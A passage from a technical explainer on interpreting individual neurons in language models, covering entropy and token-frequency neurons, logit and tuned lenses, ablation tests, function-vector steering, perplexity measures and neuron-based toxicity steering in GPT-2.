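A model can also become less confident by shifting its prediction toward each token's overall frequency. When the context gives little information about the next token, "the" is a better guess than "parency". Stolfo and colleagues compared the output of Pythia 410M with the token frequencies in its public training data. Outputs with higher entropy tended to be closer to these frequencies, as measured by KL divergence.

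They looked for final-layer neurons that control this distance and called them token frequency neurons. Such a neuron changes each logit roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency f_w:

d_w = c × log f_w, so p′_w is proportional to p_w × f_w^c

If one token is 1,000 times as frequent as another, c = 0.1 roughly doubles the ratio of its probability to the other's, and c = −0.1 roughly halves it. Unlike an entropy neuron, this neuron acts directly on the logits, and its effect is visible in the vocabulary projection. But the effect varies gradually with token frequency across the whole vocabulary. A reader who looked only at the top 30 tokens would see either very common words or very rare tokens, and might conclude that the neuron promotes function words or odd fragments.

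To isolate the effect, Stolfo and colleagues treated the centered log frequencies of all tokens as one direction, v, in the space of logits. They removed a neuron, which changed the logits from l to l′, and then restored the component along v to its old value:

adjusted logits = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / (v · v)) × v

If a neuron matters only because it moves the output along the frequency direction, the adjustment cancels the effect of removing it, just as freezing the scale does for entropy neurons. In Pythia 410M, the adjustment substantially reduced the effect of removing each of five selected neurons. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small also contain neurons for which about 60% of the effect comes from movement along this direction. In GPT-2, however, entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies much more.

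Even the direction of the slope can mislead, as with Pythia's neuron 417. Its output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet raising its activation brings the output closer to the token frequencies and makes it less confident. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average overpredicts common tokens, so moving towards their true frequencies means lowering their probabilities.

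On repeated text, the same neuron raised the model's confidence instead of lowering it, since capping its activation made the model less confident. The paper presents this as a different mechanism for modulating entropy but doesn't explain the reversal. The effect may depend on which token is most likely, as it does with suppression neurons. If the model is copying a rare name, for example, making common tokens less likely sharpens the distribution.

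### Later tests of the account

#### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through the normalization scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale never changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, while fine-tuning the model. As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for the same number of steps without making these replacements.

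In GPT-2 Medium, the same three final-layer neurons had the strongest combination of long vector and flat projection in the original, the control and the version without LayerNorm. The near-null space also remained. Removing all three neurons from the original lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only about 0.1%, while removing them from the version without LayerNorm changed neither.

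Part of this result is true by construction, because a vector that the unembedding matrix ignores can't affect the logits once the scale is fixed. The experiment does confirm that these neurons have no other important route to the output. It also shows that after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, a neuron's weights can still look exactly like those of an entropy neuron even though the neuron no longer does anything.

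The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose to 0.034, from what must be about 0.019. The paper prints 0.0019, which lies outside the reported confidence interval. Baroni and colleagues found that the disabled neurons explain only part of the change. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top three neurons from the control model gave the same entropy as removing LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. Fine-tuning alone had already weakened the neurons in the control models, which complicates the comparison. In GPT-2 XL, the control was even more confident than the version without LayerNorm, with an entropy of 2.358 against 2.381.

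GPT-2 XL's entropy neurons also seem to behave differently, but it is unclear how. The paper reports that removing the top three made the model more confident rather than less. However, the fall in entropy in GPT-2 Medium means that it also became more confident.

Another of their measurements suggests that changes in the normalization scale matter for more than entropy neurons. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's contribution to the correct token's logit at a fixed scale with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalization. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of that change. Attention heads can have much larger outputs than a typical neuron, but this result is still a reason to check the fixed-scale approximation before relying on it.

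#### Base models and their post-trained versions

Post-training a base model to follow instructions often changes how confident it is. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether entropy neurons are responsible. In each model, they selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the 25% of final-layer neurons with the longest output vectors. In five comparisons across Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the base and post-trained versions shared 8 to 10 of these neurons. For the shared neurons, a ratio that combines vector length and LogitVar was also nearly the same between the two versions, usually within 1%.

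Du and colleagues compared only weights, so their data don't support their conclusion that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. A neuron's effect on the scale depends on its activation as well as its output vector. Post-training could leave all ten output vectors untouched and still change how strongly the neurons are active, by changing earlier layers or the neurons' own input weights. The comparison does show that post-training mostly keeps the neurons that could regulate confidence. Testing whether the post-trained model uses them differently would require measuring activations in both models on the same text and removing the neurons from each.

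#### Context against stored knowledge

The repeated-text experiments suggest that some entropy neurons suppress copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with prompts that contradict facts a model learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". It classified the answer "Italy" as following the context, "France" as following stored knowledge, and anything else as neither.

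Tighidet and colleagues chose neurons by low LogitVar and high ρ. They dropped the original account's requirement of a long output vector because, in Llama 3 8B, the neurons that met the other two conditions had shorter vectors than most. How much a neuron lengthens the residual stream depends on its activation times its vector, and a gated neuron's activation can be very large, so a neuron with a short vector can still have a large effect on the normalization scale. But they didn't repeat the ablation with frozen normalization, so we don't know whether these Llama neurons work as those in GPT-2 do. They may also differ from the neurons that Du and colleagues studied in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, because that study first discarded neurons with shorter vectors.

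Tighidet and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average and checked how often the source of the answer changed. The table gives the share of all prompts for which it changed, then two specific changes, each as a share of the prompts that started with the source being changed. The figures in brackets are averages for 100 random sets of neurons.

| Model | Any change | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
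|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

The paper concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four of the five models, removing them caused more answers that had matched neither the context nor stored knowledge to become copies than removing random neurons did. The evidence is weaker for the choice between stored knowledge and the context, which the paper illustrates with "Italy" and "France". Removing entropy neurons moved more answers from stored knowledge to the context than removing random neurons in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral.

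The effects are also small, because the models always chose the most probable token, and a change in scale alone can't alter that choice in Llama or Mistral, which use RMSNorm without an offset. Any change of token in these models must come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits. The experiment therefore mostly measures entropy neurons' weakest effect, which is on the choice of token. Measuring how the probabilities of "Italy" and "France" change would be a better test of the neurons' influence on copying.

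The result depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama 3 8B, setting the activations to their average changed the source for 0.5% of prompts, while setting them to a very high value changed it for 99.5%. In GPT-2, using the median changed it for 0.2% of prompts, and using the most common value changed it for 93.8%. At an extreme activation, even a tiny direct effect can outweigh everything else in the sum, so the large percentages are weak evidence of what the neurons do in normal operation.

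### Checking a neuron with a flat projection

A neuron with a flat vocabulary projection promotes no particular tokens, but it may still be important. Flatness is also easy to overlook, because every ranked list has a top 30, even if its scores differ only by noise. Skew and kurtosis don't reveal it, because both divide by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences between scores. One has to look at the spread of the scores, preferably compared with that of other neurons in the same layer.

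If the spread is small, the next step is to compare the length of the neuron's contribution on real text (its activation times its output vector) with the length of the final residual stream. The contribution changes the scale noticeably only if it is fairly long or points along the stream.

The decisive test for a final-layer neuron is to replace its activation with its average and calculate the new probabilities twice, once with the scale recomputed and once with the old scale. This requires only the saved residual stream. If most of the change disappears when the scale is frozen, the neuron mainly regulates confidence, and a label made of tokens would be wrong. If the change remains, it comes from the token scores. In that case, it is worth checking whether the scores rise or fall with the logarithm of token frequency, because small differences spread over the whole vocabulary can add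 up.

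## Checking the reading for neurons before the final layer

The token list for a neuron before the final layer describes the neuron's effect on the output only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the neuron's layer represents tokens along the same directions as the unembedding matrix. The second is that most of the effect reaches the output directly through the residual stream, and little of it comes from how later blocks respond to the neuron.

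Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect correctly in any layer, whatever directions that layer uses. But if a layer uses different directions from the final layer, later blocks must translate its content before it can become a prediction, so the direct effect is a poor guide to the total effect. The farther a layer is from the output, the less safe it is to assume that it shares the final layer's directions or that the direct effect approximates the total effect.

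### Models on which the logit lens fails

The logit lens works only if a layer shares the output's directions, so its failures show where a layer does not. nostalgebraist's first plots came from GPT-2, which turned out to be a favorable case. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in 2021 nostalgebraist found the lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, another family of open models. nostalgebraist then tried running the model's last layer before decoding, but the readings from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo still made no sense before layer 21.

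Belrose and colleagues found similar failures in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of these models' layers, the top-ranked token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-2, the input token almost never ranked first, so the same procedure recovers different kinds of information in different models.

They also measured the lens's bias by comparing the average probability it gave each token at each layer of GPT-Neo 2.7B with the average in the model's final output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times as large, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

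Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. The directions along which states vary also drift from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. Their correction, the tuned lens, has one part for each cause:

tuned lens(x) = logit lens(A · x + b)

The vector b approximates the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A maps the layer's directions onto those of the final layer. Each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, until the decoded distribution is as close as possible to the model's final one. This took 250 steps and about 66 million tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families tested.

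A trained decoder can also pick up information that the model never uses, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In one, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most, then removed the same directions from the model's state and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model.

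The other test compared how the lens's output and the model's output change when the state is altered. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the state's values along a layer's ten most influential directions with values from another text. The two outputs changed in more similar ways in later layers, and the similarity was somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### What a corrected lens shows about one neuron

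With the normalization scale held fixed, a neuron's contribution a·v changes a tuned lens reading through the difference

(A · (x + a·v) + b) − (A · x + b) = a × (A · v)

Because the vector b cancels, the corrected token list for one neuron comes from U · A · v instead of U · v, and only the matrix A can change the order of the tokens.

This matters because b can account for most of a tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, A was close to the identity matrix, and nearly all of the difference between the two lenses came from b. In those layers, a neuron's corrected list would be almost the same as the original, even though the tuned lens predicts the model's output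 much better than the logit lens does.

Where A differs from the identity, it reflects correlations as well as causes. For example, suppose a middle layer represents recipes along some direction, and the token "salt" is common in recipes. After training, A may map this direction to a higher score for "salt" even if no later block uses it. A neuron that writes along the direction would then seem to promote "salt", although adding its vector has no effect. The causal tests make such errors less likely for the directions that influence the lens most, but they don't cover the output vectors of individual neurons.

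#### A readout based on effects

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues propose a different matrix, which they calculate from the model instead of fitting it to the output. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the residual stream changes the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. They average this derivative over positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

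Jacobian lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(J · x))

When J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For a single neuron, the corresponding list is U · J · v, which estimates the average change in each logit per unit of activation. This suits a neuron better than the tuned lens does, because a neuron adds to the state and a derivative describes the effect of adding to it. The estimate also includes the neuron's effects through later blocks.

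In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens was the most informative of the three lenses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "Mars" when the answer is "red". The Jacobian lens ranked these hidden concepts higher than the other two lenses in all six sets. The tuned lens came last and tended to show the eventual answer too early. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. On prompts that needed several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

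A correction adds little in the last few layers, where all three lenses agree. In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise too. A correction could help most with neurons in between. However, these comparisons decode whole states, so they don't show that U · J · v describes a single neuron well.

Averaging can also cancel out effects that depend on context. If a later gated neuron turns an early neuron's output into +2 for the token "not" in half of all texts and −2 in the other half, the average is zero, and the list doesn't show the strong effect. Calculating the derivative on one text avoids this problem.

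By default, the average covers effects on all later positions, and for Sonnet 4.5 the calculation leaves out the last layer because including it sometimes added noise. Someone who wants to know how a neuron affects the next token would instead restrict the average to the neuron's own position, which the researchers also tried, and include the last layer.

### Comparing the direct effect with the total effect

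A lens is no substitute for intervening on the neuron itself. The check uses texts on which the neuron is strongly active. The direct effect is d_w, computed with the scale s from the normal run. For the total effect, one replaces the activation with its average, recomputes every later block, and subtracts the new logits from the original ones. Each effect is a list with one number per vocabulary token. Before comparing the lists, one subtracts from each its average under the model's output distribution, which removes constants that don't affect the probabilities.

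Suppose a neuron's direct effect on "tea" is +0.8. If its total effect is +0.75, and the direct and total effects on the other leading tokens are also close, the vocabulary projection describes the neuron well on that text. If the total effect on "tea" is −0.3, the projection is misleading there, even if its top tokens are all drinks.

A mismatch can arise in several ways. In the table below, a single later component responds to the neuron, and all numbers are contributions to one token's logit. The total effect is the neuron's direct contribution plus the change in the later component's contribution.

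| Case | Neuron's direct contribution | Later component, neuron intact | Later component, neuron removed | Total effect of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Compensation | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 2 |

With compensation, a backup component becomes active only when the neuron is missing, so removing the neuron barely changes the output. In the normal run, the neuron still supplies the 2 points, and its token list correctly describes its contribution. With erasure, the later component cancels the neuron's vector whenever it appears. The vector never reaches the unembedding matrix in the normal run, so the token list describes an effect that doesn't exist.

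Removing the neuron has a small total effect under both compensation and erasure, so the total alone can't distinguish them. The later component's contribution in the normal run can, because it is zero under compensation and strongly negative under erasure. Erasure could be useful to a model because an early neuron may write information that only the next few layers need, and clearing it afterwards frees those directions for other content.

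A simpler possible cause of a small total effect is redundancy, where other neurons already promote the same token so strongly that losing one hardly changes the probabilities, even if no component responds to the loss. The robustness that Lad and colleagues found when they deleted middle layers could come from either redundancy or compensation. Measuring logits instead of probabilities separates the two, because under pure redundancy the token's logit still falls by the neuron's full contribution.

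The replacement value can itself cause responses in later blocks. Setting an activation to zero or to a very high value may put the residual stream in a state that those blocks never normally receive. For their exchange test, Belrose and colleagues took replacement values from other texts, since the model had at least produced those values itself. If a neuron's total effect changes sign depending on whether the replacement is the average or a value from another text, neither result is a good basis for a label.

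To test how strongly later blocks respond to a typical neuron, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues fed neurons' output vectors to the next layer's feed-forward block and measured the length of the block's output. At every depth, the median length was about the same as for random directions. The directions that their Jacobian lens assigns to tokens produced outputs up to about ten times as long.

So the next feed-forward block doesn't seem especially sensitive to a typical neuron's output. This supports the direct path less than it may appear to, because even a random direction gets some response, and weak responses can add up over dozens of later blocks. The test also presented each vector without the rest of the residual stream, and we can learn little from a median about the few neurons that matter for a given prediction.

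### Tracing the routes in between

When a neuron's direct and total effects differ, one can test which later blocks cause the difference. Removing the neuron again while holding the normalization scale and the outputs of all later blocks at their values from the normal run reproduces the direct effect. Each later block is then allowed to respond in turn, with the others still fixed. If the direct effect on a token is 0.5, the total effect is 2, and releasing only the feed-forward block of layer 25 brings the effect to 1.9, then that block accounts for most of the difference. Repeating the procedure on the block's neurons can show which of them are involved.

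The effects of separate routes may not sum to the total effect, because a later block may respond only when two earlier ones have changed together. The reverse test, in which everything except the suspected block responds, is therefore also worth running.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used a test of this second kind on vectors that represent concepts. They split each vector into a part made of a few of their lens's token directions and a remainder with about 93% of the variance. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Exchanging the item's token part for another item's brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, while exchanging the remainder did so in 5%. When the researchers exchanged the remainder again but held the state's values along the relevant token directions at their normal level in every layer and position,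 the 5% fell to zero. The remainder's small effect had evidently depended on later layers rebuilding the concept along the token directions.

A large model has too many routes to test them all. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) shows how fully small models can be described by translating them into RASP, a programming language with operations that mirror those of a transformer. If every LayerNorm behaves like a fixed linear operation, a GPT-2-style model can be rewritten exactly as a program with separate variables for separate routes, but the program's size grows exponentially with the model's depth.

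Huang and colleagues then prune the program. They train gates that switch routes off, penalizing each route that stays and any departure from the original output. They accept the result if its predictions match the original model's on at least 90% of inputs, where an input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every relevant position. For small models trained on tasks such as copying or matching brackets, pruning often left a short, readable program if the model also handled inputs longer than those it was trained on. The method didn't succeed for models that failed on longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms.

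Their construction also shows how to read a vector along a route. Suppose a neuron's output vector v reaches the logits mainly through one attention head in a later layer, and let H be the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. Ignoring normalization, the informative token list then comes from U · H · v rather than U · v, where U is the unembedding matrix. The head may turn a vector with no clear pattern in its token list into one that clearly promotes a group of tokens. Routes through feed-forward blocks have no such fixed matrix, because the nonlinear function makes a block's response to v depend on the rest of the state.

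### Effects from earlier positions

So far the neuron and the prediction have been at the same position. A neuron before the last attention block can also influence predictions at later positions, because attention copies information forward. Its direct effect on those later predictions is exactly zero, because it can only reach them through an attention block. Its vocabulary projection describes the prediction at its own position.

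In *ADAG*, a paper on describing circuits automatically, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a "locality bias" of labels that come from the logit lens. To measure how often it matters, they ran the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. For every position, they estimated how much each neuron at that position and all earlier ones contributed to the logit of the actual next token. Then they recorded the position of the strongest contributor in each layer.

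In the first layer, the strongest contributor was at an earlier position more than half the time. The share at the prediction's own position was higher in later layers and must be 100% in the final layer.

Halfway through a document, there are 63 earlier positions and one current position, so even in the first layer, the strongest neuron is at the current position far more often than it would be by chance. The figures cover only the strongest neuron in each layer, which may account for a small part of the layer's total contribution. The estimates come from gradients that treat attention patterns as fixed, so they count what attention copies forward but miss any effect a neuron has by changing those patterns.

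An ablation therefore has to specify the positions at which the neuron is removed. Removing an early neuron only at the position where the model makes the prediction can have almost no effect, even when removing it throughout the text changes the prediction a lot. Comparing the two effects directly measures how much of the neuron's influence comes from earlier positions.

Arora and colleagues replace the vocabulary projection with a neuron's estimated contributions to the top candidate tokens on real prompts. They group neurons with similar profiles and have a language model describe each group's effect on the output. For eight groups that help answer questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", another model used these descriptions to predict the contributions, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human labels. The comparison somewhat favors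 the automatic descriptions, because the pipeline writes several for each group and keeps the one with the best score. Unlike the vocabulary projection, these descriptions can account for a neuron's indirect effects on the output.

### Vectors that steer without promoting the answer

Function vectors show how badly the reading can fail for a vector that enters the residual stream early. Adding a multiple of a function vector to the residual stream in one layer can make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, with no examples in the prompt. Researchers construct the vector by averaging the residual stream over prompts that include worked examples of the task and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Like a neuron's output vector, a function vector is fixed and is added to the residual stream with variable strength, so researchers can project it onto the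 vocabulary in the same way.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even for tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate, such as forming plurals, the 50 highest-scoring tokens looked random and included "deo", "aber" and "aday". Across the models, on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens were a correct answer to any question in the task.

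A vector shared by all countries can't pick out Paris, but one that simply promoted capital cities would have many of them at the top of its list, and these vectors don't. Steering toward capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B worked best when Nadaf added the vector in layer 4 of 32, which left 28 layers to turn the instruction into an answer. Giving the first letter of a word was a partial exception. In the same model, about 82% of the top tokens for that task were single characters, though not the correct letters.

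The clearest case of later layers producing a vector's effect comes from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on a task about the colors of objects. When Nadaf added the function vector, the share of inputs with the correct color among the logit lens's top ten tokens rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. The answer became readable in the residual stream even though the vector's own token list was incoherent. A neuron in an early layer could in principle also have an incoherent token list and a large, specific effect.

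Nadaf claims more broadly that steering can work through pathways the logit lens doesn't detect. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed 10% accuracy, while the lens never had the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of unsteered inputs. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% and the lens 5.6%. Steering averaged 66.5% over eight prompt templates, so the 88% probably comes from the best one. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the other 62 combinations.

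Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately. Even after steering, the lens showed the capital for at most 7.8% of inputs in any layer. But at the end of the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction. If a steered model names the capital but the lens doesn't show it there, the model probably started with other words, such as "the city of", so the miss isn't evidence of a hidden pathway.

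Nadaf also tried a version of the tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps (the paper counts 14 cases for this test and 10 elsewhere). Unlike the full matrix in Belrose and colleagues' version, his version rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, so it can't undo a rotation. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the layers merely use different directions. A small neural network trained to read the answer from the unsteered states succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. Three of the five failures concern object colors, where a few common colors are correct so often that a control network trained on shuffled answers did just as well, so the test couldn't have found the information even if it was there.

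The evidence from the vectors' own projections doesn't have these problems. But the vectors are averages over many prompts, and Nadaf multiplied them by up to five and chose the best layer and multiplier for each task. A single neuron at its usual activation is a much smaller intervention. The result therefore shows that an incoherent list doesn't prove an effect is weak or random, but it doesn't show how many neurons behave like this.

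### When to trust the token list

The best evidence that an early neuron's list is reliable is agreement between the neuron's direct and total effects on texts not used to choose the label. The tokens that gain most when the neuron is active should come from the same group as the top of the list, and they should gain by similar amounts. Agreement on one text is weak evidence. It is also useful to compare the neuron with a random vector of the same length, added in the same layer. If the random vector's direct and total effects agree equally well, most small changes made at that layer pass straight through, and the agreement shows little about this neuron.

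The reading is also more credible if the token list hardly changes when U · J · v replaces U · v. This first check takes little compute because one J works for every neuron in a layer. A large change means that later blocks usually transform the neuron's output, and an ablation can then show what happens on a given text.

Several results count against the list even when its tokens form a neat group:

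- **The total effect is much larger than the direct effect.** The neuron works mainly through later components, and its own top tokens may have nothing to do with the outcome.
- **The total effect is near zero, and a later component cancels the neuron's vector in the normal run.** The promoted tokens never gain anything from the neuron.
- **The effect on the same token changes sign between texts, although the activation has the same sign.** A later block decides what the neuron's output means, so no fixed list can describe it.
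- **Removing the neuron at earlier positions matters more than removing it at the current one.** Its main influence on the prediction passes through attention.

A neuron with an incoherent token list is still worth ablating. If the ablation changes the probabilities of the same group of tokens across many texts, those tokens make a better label than the ones in the vocabulary projection. The label should also specify the texts, because later layers may transform the same vector differently in other contexts.

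## Measuring the effect on perplexity and fluency

Even when we know which tokens a neuron makes more likely, we still have to measure how much it affects the text a model writes. Researchers usually do this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Many papers also report "fluency", but they use the word for several different measurements, and the same intervention can look harmless on one and very damaging on another.

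### Four measurements called fluency

The most common measure is perplexity on fixed text. Researchers run the original and altered models over the same human-written passages and score each next token. Because the text is identical, they can compare the two runs token by token and detect very small effects. But the model always continues from the human author's words, even where it would have chosen a different one. If an intervention makes a wrong word likely at one point, only that token's loss rises, even if the word would have made the rest of a generated paragraph incoherent.

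Researchers can also let the altered model write and have a second, unaltered model score the result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) does this with Gemma-2-9B. The score reflects errors that build on each other, but any text that is easy to predict scores well, including repetition, while a well-written sentence on an unexpected subject scores worse. Suppose a steered model writes "hair" 20 times, and the scoring model gives the first "hair" a probability of 0.001 and each later one 0.9. The perplexity is about 1.6, far lower than for a normal sentence.

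N-gram entropy detects repetition by measuring how evenly a text is spread over different n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. The 20 repetitions of "hair" contain 19 identical pairs, so their entropy is 0 bits. If all 19 pairs were different, the entropy would be about 4.2 bits, the maximum for a text of this length. However, 20 random words would reach the same maximum as a good sentence. The maximum also rises with length, so the texts being compared must be equally long.

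The last option is to use a judge model. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, has GPT-4o rate each text 0, 1 or 2 on three questions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) lists them as whether the text is correct English (the fluency rating), whether it follows the instruction, and whether it includes the target concept naturally. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A judge can detect both repetition and nonsense. But a three-point scale is too coarse for the small shifts in probability that one neuron usually causes, and the combined score doesn't show whether a text failed on grammar or on content.

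### From logit changes to perplexity

For fixed text, the effect of a neuron on perplexity follows from its effect on the logits. Let p be the model's distribution before a change d in the logits, and p′ the distribution after it. If token w comes next, the loss rises by log p_w − log p′_w. Suppose the text followed the model's own distribution, so that each token w really came next with probability p_w. The expected rise in loss would then be

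KL(p, p′) = log(sum over j of p_j exp(d_j)) − average of d under p

This is the KL divergence from p to p′, which is never negative. For small changes, it is roughly half the variance of d under p:

expected rise ≈ ½ × average under p of (d − average of d under p)²

In the four-token example, where the neuron adds 1 to the logit of B and subtracts 1 from that of D, the variance is 0.2875. Half of that gives an estimated expected rise in loss of 0.144 nats. The exact rise is 0.145 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.16. Because the approximation is quadratic, doubling a small change in the logits roughly quadruples the expected rise.

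The variance weights each token by its probability, so a neuron that changes only the logits of improbable tokens has little effect on perplexity. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 raises the expected perplexity by about 12%, while the same increase for a token with probability 1 in 10,000 raises it by about 0.007%.

This helps explain why late neurons can change perplexity. In the final layer, d follows directly from the vocabulary projection, and no later block can offset it. Some late neurons are also active mainly where the tokens they affect are plausible, such as the neuron that lowers the scores of years where a year might come next. Their scores then differ among tokens with substantial probability, which makes the variance large. The formula also holds for neurons in earlier layers, but there d must be the total effect.

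Real text doesn't follow the model's distribution exactly. If tokens actually occur with frequencies q, the rise in loss has another term:

rise in loss ≈ (average of d under p − average of d under q) + half the variance of d under p

The first part can be positive or negative, so an intervention can lower perplexity by correcting an error in the model's predictions. When researchers remove a neuron from a trained model, this part should roughly cancel over text like the training data, because if making the neuron's output vector slightly longer or shorter still lowered the average loss, training would already have done so. That leaves the half-variance, apart from the effects of penalties on large weights and changes in the normalization scale. This argument doesn't apply to steering, which pushes a neuron to activations that training never favored in those contexts.

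Averaging over a long text can also hide a strong effect. If a neuron changes the loss by 0.145 nats on the 1% of tokens where it is active, overall perplexity changes by less than 0.15%.

### Perplexity can change while the top token stays the same

An entropy neuron can change perplexity without changing which token ranks first. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability of the correct token. Dividing all logits in the four-token example by 1.25 raises perplexity from 2.0 to 2.2 if the most likely token, A, is correct, but lowers it from 20 to 13.9 if the least likely token, D, is correct.

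A model that always picks the top token would write the same text with or without this rescaling. In fixed text, the rescaling can raise perplexity on easy passages, where the model's top token is usually right, and lower it on hard ones.

The next table compares this change with the one made by the neuron that raises B and lowers D. The perplexities are for text that follows the original distribution.

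| Change to the logits | Perplexity | Entropy | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 1.14 | A |
| B raised by 1, D lowered by 1 | 3.62 | 0.98 | B |
| All divided by 1.25 | 3.16 | 1.21 | A |

Both changes raise perplexity, but one makes the model more confident and the other less, and only the first changes the chosen token.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

Geva and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 write less toxic text by activating neurons chosen by their token lists. They searched the lists for words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten neurons by hand in under five minutes, and fixed each activation at 3, a relatively high value. The model then continued 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, writing 20 tokens for each. A completion counted as toxic if the Perspective API, an automatic rating service, scored it above 0.5.

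They compared the result with three alternatives. The first picked ten neurons at random from those whose top tokens got a low toxicity score from the same service. The second, self-debiasing, lowered the probability of words that became more likely when an added instruction encouraged toxic text. The third blocked a list of words.

| Method | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
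| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons with low automatic toxicity scores | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked neurons reduced toxic completions by 47%, more than any other method, and threats by 63%. Perplexity rose by 17%, which Geva and colleagues call relatively small. This equals a loss increase of about 0.15 nats per token, the same as if the ten neurons had changed every prediction about as much as in the four-token example.

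The automatically chosen neurons are close to a random control, because most token lists are presumably not toxic. These neurons reduced toxicity by only 10%, so the words on the hand-picked lists evidently matter. But they raised perplexity by 2.1, compared with 3.6 for the hand-picked neurons. More than half of the hand-picked neurons' increase may therefore come from holding any ten neurons at a high activation. The comparison is rough because the two groups were not matched by layer or by the length of their output vectors.

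The fall in toxicity doesn't show that the steered text is good, since a completion that keeps repeating "thank" would also count as non-toxic. The paper doesn't specify which text it used to compute perplexity, so 25.3 could measure either damage to ordinary prediction or the quality of the completions. The paper also tests only one activation value. The ten neurons come from layers 14 to 23 of a 24-layer model, so at most one is in the final layer. For the others, later layers could have changed the effect that the token lists suggest.

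### Removing GPT-2's last feed-forward layer

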